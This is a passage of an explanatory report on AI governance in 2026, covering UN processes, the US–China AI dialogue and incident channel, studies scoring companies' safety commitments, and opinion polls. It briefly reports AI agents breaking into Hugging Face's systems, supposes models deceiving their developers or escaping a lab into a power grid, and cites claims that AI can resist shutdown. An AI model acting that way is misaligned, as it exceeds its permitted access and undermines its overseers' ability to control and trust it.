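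The administration also has a commercial interest, since a global regulator might slow sales of American AI abroad. In New Delhi in February, Kratsios had presented American AI as the way for partner countries to gain technological independence, saying that American companies would build the infrastructure and the buyers would own it (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). This interest can matter even if his argument about sovereignty is sincere.

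The United States held this position before the summer's incidents and did not change it afterward. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports the same total rejection in September 2025, and AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports it again in February.

The US position still leaves room for some agreements. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Trump told the Assembly in 2025 that he wanted an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. Before the September meeting, his officials also discussed an incident notification system with China. The administration seems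 most opposed to institutions with authority over American companies, which makes Amodei's narrow agreements more realistic than Bengio's licences, at least until 2029.

### What the General Assembly has agreed

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build and use AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote and cover only civilian AI, and neither mentions superintelligence.

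In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political declaration on digital technology. Guterres, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, calls it "the first universal agreement on AI governance". It is universal in that the whole Assembly adopted it, but it is not legally binding. Its two most definite promises on AI were to create a scientific panel and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly kept both in August 2025 with resolution 79/325.

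The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Guterres listed its goals as safe and trustworthy systems, national rules that work together, and open innovation, including open-source tools. Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarise each meeting, and governments do not negotiate an agreed text. The first full meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, could therefore give governments the panel's preliminary findings and a record of one another's views, but no commitments. The second meeting is due in New York in 2027. Afterwards, governments are to look for "common understandings" on AI to use when they review the Compact.

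The Assembly can act without American support. It appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, though the panel only gives advice. A majority could just as easily pass a resolution to regulate American companies, but the companies could ignore it.

### Guterres's proposals and the Bridgetown summit

In the summer of 2023, António Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but acknowledged that only member states could create one. He also urged them to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

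In October 2023 Guterres set up an advisory body with 39 members from governments, companies and universities. Its final report, a year later, recommended the panel and the Dialogue, which member states have since created, and a fund to help poorer countries. The report considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. Guterres was still proposing the fund in November 2026, although a UN-supported training network had grown to 27 centres, according to WAM (2026).

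In September 2026, Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, a phrase close to Amodei's. His office gives him no power to control how fast AI is developed.

He made his most specific proposal on 23 November at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. According to dpa-AFX, he called on member states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The Brussels Times reports that he wanted them to establish it by the following year, with credible, independent oversight.

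Guterres gave more detail about the purposes of cooperation than about the framework's terms. He wanted countries to use common terminology, make their safety assessments comparable, share lessons from serious incidents, and be able to test AI for local conditions. He did not assume that one set of rules would suit every country. Such a framework would help regulators understand each other's evidence, but would not limit how capable an AI system may become. It is unclear whether the independent overseers would inspect companies or only review what governments report. Inspectors would need access that companies now grant voluntarily.

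Member states would negotiate, but a call from a summit does not start formal talks. The Assembly would normally have to pass a resolution setting out who negotiates, on what, and by when. It could do so by majority vote, as it did for the panel, though a majority could not make the United States take part. Guterres set a deadline but leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it.

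The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, doubted that there was much time. "The horse has already bolted from the stables," she said. China had warned about a runaway horse three years earlier. Guterres said that power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for this.

In a video message to the summit, President Macron suggested another way to put pressure on companies, which was to make agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call a condition for access to markets. A large market can impose such a condition without the UN, and the EU already imposes its own conditions through the AI Act. Macron also said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, compared with the six countries in press reports.

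### Whether the UN is the right forum

Supporters of the UN argue that only a forum open to every country can make legitimate rules for a technology that affects them all. At the Dialogue's launch in 2025, Guterres said that, for the first time, "every country will have a seat at the table of AI." Twenty countries backed the September declaration and six backed the November one, and most states are not members of the G20. Countries with no AI industry could still suffer from a loss of control over AI, and they have no say in what companies in California or Hangzhou build.

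This is a strong argument for including them at some stage, but it does not make the UN the only legitimate forum. States may make treaties in any forum they choose, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was legitimate although only two states negotiated it. States that make a treaty elsewhere can also open it to all other states later.

Critics say the UN is too slow. It took 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first full meeting of the Dialogue, and no part of that process was meant to produce a binding rule. Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons has nearly passed, and at Bridgetown he was still asking for a ban. AI is developing so quickly that a framework negotiated at this pace could be out of date before it was finished. The Security Council moved much faster in 2001, when it imposed binding counterterrorism obligations on all states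 17 days after the September 11 attacks. The UN can act quickly when the permanent members agree, so its slowness on AI is partly a sign that they disagree.

A more serious objection is that the UN cannot bind the United States and China, but this applies to every other forum too. That includes the G20, where Britain hopes to agree what 10 Downing Street calls a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not "in the driver's seat" in discussions on AI but had not "been kicked out of the car yet".

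The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how the UN could still be useful. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states demanded changes, the General Assembly commended the revised treaty in June 1968, and it opened for signature that July. Through these negotiations, the countries without nuclear weapons obtained a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, which the first American and Soviet drafts did not contain. They have complained ever since that the nuclear powers have not kept this promise.

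## The United States and China

The United States and the Soviet Union could draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty between them because they owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. The United States and China have a similar position in AI. Most developers of frontier models are American, and their closest competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Computing power is concentrated in the same two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75% of the computing performance in its data in the United States and 15% in China, though the data covered only 10–20% of the world's total. An agreement would need both governments to cover most of the companies that might build superintelligence.

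So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about incidents, but they have not agreed to limit anything. They also tend to publish separate and differing accounts of their meetings.

### Talks under Biden

The two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account, in which each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides announced no agreement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

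In Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had until then resisted saying so in public. The declaration was political and included no verification, and the two countries probably gave up little by making it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. But both governments included the point in their published summaries of the meeting, so each can quote the other's words back to it, which is not true of everything they announced in 2026.

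### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and Xi met in May, September and November.

| Meeting | Both sides reported | Only the American side reported | Only the Chinese side reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI | An agreement to start talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | A planned memorandum on military crisis communication |
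| Shenzhen, November | A general wish to cooperate on AI safety | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Xi's call to keep AI always under human control |

The White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The claim that the leaders agreed to launch a dialogue between governments on AI comes from *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by CISS, a centre at China's Tsinghua University. Later reporting supports the claim. By July, according to Asia Times (2026), Reuters was reporting that the two governments planned official talks on AI.

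After the Washington summit of 23–25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both lists include, in almost the same words, plans for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents.

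Agreeing to exchange views commits the two states to very little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described more useful cooperation. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology. This was only one side's expectation, and neither list includes a commitment to it.

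The record of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is the thinnest. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the White House had issued no readout by the next day. The American version comes mostly from a television interview with CNBC on 20 November, in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement.

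A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target or a defence system that shoots down missiles faster than a person can react, but a rule about launching major operations might cover neither. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves an operation in the morning could count as involved in everything the machines do that afternoon. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

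In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still be right, because the agreement he described resembles the one on nuclear weapons and fits what Xi says in public. But other countries will find it hard to hold China to a promise it has not published. The leaders did issue a written declaration that day with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

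### Whether the dialogue has met

Shortly before Xi's September visit, the two countries discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time, according to China's state radio, so the dialogue had met once before the leaders formally created it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that threaten national security.

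Neither government appears to have announced a separate session in November, so the Shenzhen summit may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the September text that way, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, the second session was part of a meeting that also covered trade, drugs and Taiwan. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on the technology would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

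Nobody has publicly defined an "incident" either. In November, Bessent referred to "serious incidents", which narrows the meaning only slightly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much this leaves open to interpretation. An American company's agents had broken into the systems of another company based in the United States, so an official in Washington could reasonably have called it a domestic matter. An official in Beijing might have wanted to know at once that such agents were loose on the internet. It would be even harder to classify a case in which a model deceived its developers inside a laboratory and harmed nobody. Other countries could learn a lot from such a case, but the company and its government would have strong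 reasons to keep it quiet.

### What "super intelligence" means in Washington

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, including the chatbots people already use. The talks that the American side calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue therefore need not be a negotiation about superintelligence (ASI). The term has spread through official material. In September the menu on the White House website included "Lead the World in AI". Two months later, when the White House published *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), the same item read "Lead the World in SI".

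China has not adopted the new term. According to the American list, both leaders agreed to use it, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which acknowledges the term without adopting it.

The renaming makes American statements hard to interpret. When Bessent warned on CNBC of "SI-based" attacks from Chinese models, he meant attacks by existing systems. Trump's meaning was less clear on 20 November, when he said "Problem is, it may be too super" just before announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He could have meant AI that outperforms humans or the models now on sale.

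It also leaves the administration without a separate term for ASI. Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence can now sound like a bill to ban AI to someone who has adopted the official vocabulary. That may suit the bill's opponents, though there is no evidence that Trump chose the name for this reason.

### The American position

Trump went into the September summit opposed to new limits. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI* reports that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". He argued that the United States was ahead and that guardrails might end its lead.

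Vice President JD Vance had explained the worry behind this in a New York Times interview in May 2025. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. This is a more open position than Trump's. Vance treated a halt as something the United States might want but could not safely do alone, which leaves a reason to negotiate that he would not have if he thought the danger was a hoax.

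By November Trump sounded closer to Vance. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. His condition was that regulation should not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day he said that "whoever wins SI wins" in the same press conference where he announced the joint guardrails.

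KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the guardrails a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. It also reports that he had given no details of their content, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He was under pressure at home, where a growing number of technical outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Few people would have predicted his shift in rhetoric two months earlier, but it has not yet changed what any American company must do.

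Bessent argues that cooperation and competition are separate matters, and that requiring a human in major military operations has nothing to do with the race. He is probably right about that example, because an army can keep a human in command and still try to build the best models. His argument is weaker for the testing he hoped to discuss with China, because thorough tests before release take time, and a government that wants above all to stay ahead will be tempted to cut them short. In a post that Stan quotes, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set another limit when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

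The toughest American measure that week came on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips that they can rent in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Unlike anything in the dialogue, the rule binds companies and carries penalties. It may slow Chinese AI, but its purpose is to preserve an American lead, and it does not limit American developers.

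Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent says much the same, more approvingly. China, however, has little reason to accept joint limits that would keep it in second place.

### The Chinese position

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about losing control of AI. He said at the White House in September that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. He has not said what a government should do if a company cannot meet that standard. China's binding rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

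Xi also asked for something in return, telling Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. This is an appeal for cooperation on safety and, fairly plainly, a complaint about chip controls. China could accept tests or limits in exchange for the United States selling it more chips, but neither side has publicly proposed such a bargain.

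China is also seeking support from other countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and standards. Asia Times reports that a year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. Such a body could one day host agreements on extreme risk, and many governments might prefer it to one run from Washington. However, the proposed body's stated purpose is mostly to spread AI, and China has not suggested that it should limit how capable AI becomes.

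In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

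Given Sheehan's comparison, the essay is good evidence that the Party now considers the subject fit for serious discussion. A sceptic could reply that an essay doesn't bind ministries or companies, and that China gains diplomatically from sounding responsible while the American president talks about winning. Both readings could be true. China's economic planning agency promised the same month to speed up AI legislation. If the resulting law covers systems still in development, the essay will look more like a guide to policy.

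### The incident channel and the Cold War hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The hotline reduced the risk that a misunderstanding would start a war, but it did not limit weapons, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

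Less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union joined Britain in signing a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and in 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed on their first limits on missiles. People who see the AI channel as a step towards limits can point to this history, but the hotline probably did not lead to the test ban, which negotiators had been working on since 1958. More likely, the Cuban crisis frightened both governments into doing several things at once.

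The AI channel could prevent a disaster even if it never leads to any limits. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and got into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would probably take it for an American attack. The United States might prevent retaliation by immediately telling China that nobody had ordered the intrusion and sharing technical details to help stop it. Bessent seems to have had such a case in mind when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

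But Beijing might not believe the warning, because a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. Records of what the agents had done would help, if the company was willing to hand them over. Chinese officials might also not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

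A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. The armed forces track their own nuclear weapons, but AI agents belong to companies. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the White House could not have warned anyone on the first day, even with a perfect channel to Beijing. No federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to the government. The channel would be much more useful if each country first made its own companies report quickly, which either could do without waiting for the other.

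The fear that the channel will replace limits is reasonable, because the channel lets both leaders say they have acted on AI safety while placing almost no burden on their companies. In September, Trump seemed to intend nothing more, since he accepted the channel but resisted guardrails. His promise of joint guardrails in November is modest evidence that he intends more. Stronger evidence would be a text like the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, which required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. That agreement gave officials a definition to work from, but it came eight years after the hotline. The same delay would put a US-Chinese definition of an AI incident in 2034. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

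## Studies of whether AI safety promises are kept

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing depends on companies telling their governments when something goes wrong. In 2023 several American companies promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information about dangerous AI capabilities. Researchers have since checked how well companies kept this and other promises to governments. The results vary widely between companies, and researchers have hardly tested the promises about extreme risk.

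### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the companies had promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The questions covered whether each company stored its weights securely, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

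A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues did not count leaks, journalism or outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed the scores on which the two had disagreed. The researchers attribute many of these disagreements to vague wording in the commitments.

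The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir gets zero in the text but full marks in the score table. At least ten companies got zero. They may still have protected their models, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But for each of the three questions, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably publish more. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

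The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Companies that made no such products got full marks automatically.

One question came close to covering loss of control. It was whether a company tested its models for a list of dangers that included biological weapons, hacking, bias and the ability to copy themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for all of them. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by giving a federal testing institute access to their models.

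The scores do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For instance, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies would probably advertise that even without the commitments.

### Frameworks published after Seoul

After the February 2025 deadline for the Seoul companies' safety frameworks, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarises the results as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

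By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count. METR's total is higher than The Midas Project's partly because METR checked only whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project also judged its content.

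A company can publish a safety framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure how much each company promised on paper. They ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would still score only 54%. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

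Some companies later weakened their promises. In February 2025, xAI said that outsiders would test its safeguards, but it dropped this promise in August. Its February draft also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final framework omitted them. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, but later removed the figure. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. If every company reasons this way, each can justify lowering its standards when a competitor does.

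The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies change their approach as long as they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so even the small ones look like breaches. In February 2026, Anthropic made a much bigger change by dropping its pledge to pause, but it met the requirement because it explained its reasons at length. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has revised its policy at least four times since then, so any score for it soon goes out of date.

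### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House it would publish such reports for major new models. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April.

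On 29 August, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that PauseAI published. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they wanted Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, name all outside testers, and treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.

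Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. But it told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it. In April, Google's head of product for Gemini had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", although Google had already offered the model to all its free users.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, which weakens the complaint about delay. The lawmakers had a better case on outside testing. Signatories promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks. Google's April report mentioned outside testers but did not name them, though Google could still argue that explaining their role does not require naming them.

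PauseAI said it singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had not yet published one for Grok 4.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face incident.

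| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
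| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F | F |

The institute has a stake in the subject because it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers chose their own weightings, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far they disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a justification for every score. Mistral, one of four companies that did not answer the survey, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but anyone can check factual findings, such as whether a company lacks a framework.

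The reviewers used their own standards of good practice to grade companies, so a low grade does not always mean that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F, but only Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Anthropic came first, although the Future of Life Institute says that it and three other companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do.

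### Scoring governments

Researchers can score governments in much the same way. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gives each G7 member +1, 0 or -1 for full, partial or no compliance with selected summit promises.

The same scale could apply to the Seoul ministers' statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes it as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The Paris statement nine months later did not mention thresholds. A scorer who expected published proposals by then would probably give -1. Another might give 0 if a government's testing institute had worked on the subject, because the ministers had promised to develop proposals but had not promised to agree on them.

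### Scoring a promise to stop

In the strongest Seoul promise, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. None of the company studies above established whether any company had kept this promise. Wang and colleagues scored a different set of promises, while The Midas Project and SaferAI mainly judged what companies had written.

This promise is hard to score because it applies only once a model has become too dangerous, and the company usually decides what that means. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Companies often used words such as "severe". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they intended to do, and it would be difficult to show that they had broken a promise of that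 kind.

A scorer would need to know whether the company set a threshold in advance, whether the model crossed it, whether safeguards kept the risk within the limit, and, if not, whether the company stopped. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and its new model succeeds in three out of ten tests. The company trains the public version to refuse such requests, releases it, and uses an unrestricted version in-house to help build the next model.

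| Question | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company set a threshold in advance? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the model cross it? | Yes, it broke in three times | No, it usually failed |
| Did safeguards keep the risk within the limit? | No, the in-house version has none | Yes, the public version refuses |
| Did the company stop? | No, so it broke its promise | No, but it didn't have to |

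Both scorers can defend their answers from the text. The strict scorer can note that the promise covers development as well as deployment. The lenient scorer can reply that companies may continue if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough, which leaves the judgement to the companies. A threshold of two successes in ten tests would settle whether the model had crossed it, but the scorers would still disagree about the in-house version unless the promise specified whether that version counted.

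The lenient scorer also has to decide whether to mark the promise as kept or not yet tested. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for labelling to companies that had nothing to label. Under that rule, a company would get full marks here if it set its threshold so high that no model reached it.

California's attorney general may face similar questions under SB 53. Stelling and colleagues write that it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

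### The limits of scoring

Even a precise promise is hard to score from public documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underrate a company that has good practices but doesn't describe them, and overrate one that ignores its own policy. Mistral, for example, has published no framework, but it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give one to the European Commission's AI Office. The kind of auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord of September 2026 could see more if the companies gave them access.

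A high score also does not mean that a company has its models under control. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, but its agents broke into Hugging Face about 18 months after the study's cut-off. The break-in doesn't prove the score wrong, because Wang and colleagues scored what OpenAI had published about an earlier generation of models.

Some promises would do little even if companies kept them. Cohere's framework excludes the risks of AI acting autonomously or copying itself because the company considers research on them immature. That may be reasonable for the models Cohere makes now, but the company could keep every promise in its framework without doing anything about loss of control.

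## Surveys of the public and of lawmakers

Most Americans in recent polls think AI is developing too fast and want the government to keep it under human control, and many people in Britain and Europe are worried too. Public indifference therefore does not explain the lack of binding rules on superintelligence. But few American voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, so a politician who ignores it probably loses few votes. There is much less evidence about what legislators think.

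### American opinion on superhuman AI

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults and released it with its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. The pollsters told respondents that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", then asked whether and how companies should develop it (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

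Of those polled, 64% opposed developing superintelligence under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who said it should never be developed and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. The poll is therefore good evidence of support for a moratorium, but fewer than a third of respondents chose a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

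The pollsters asked the same question about "expert-level" AI, which would perform as well as skilled human experts. The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 17% said never and 40% said not until it was safe. The share who wanted a permanent ban was nearly twice as high for superhuman AI, but total opposition was only seven points higher.

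The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the survey's wording matters. The descriptions were fairly balanced, mentioning enormous benefits as well as extreme risks. But respondents also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, they had also just rated extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI, which may have made them more cautious.

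Some of the answers are hard to turn into a policy. In the same poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. These respondents might want a pause first and strict rules afterwards, or they might favor any option that sounds cautious.

Among people who did best on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who did worst. The institute presents this as a sign that knowledge leads to caution. But the correct answers included AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so the quiz partly measured how much people had heard about the dangers. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more open than average to unrestricted development.

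### Ban, pause or slow down

An earlier poll asked about prevention more directly. YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, and 63% of voters said regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

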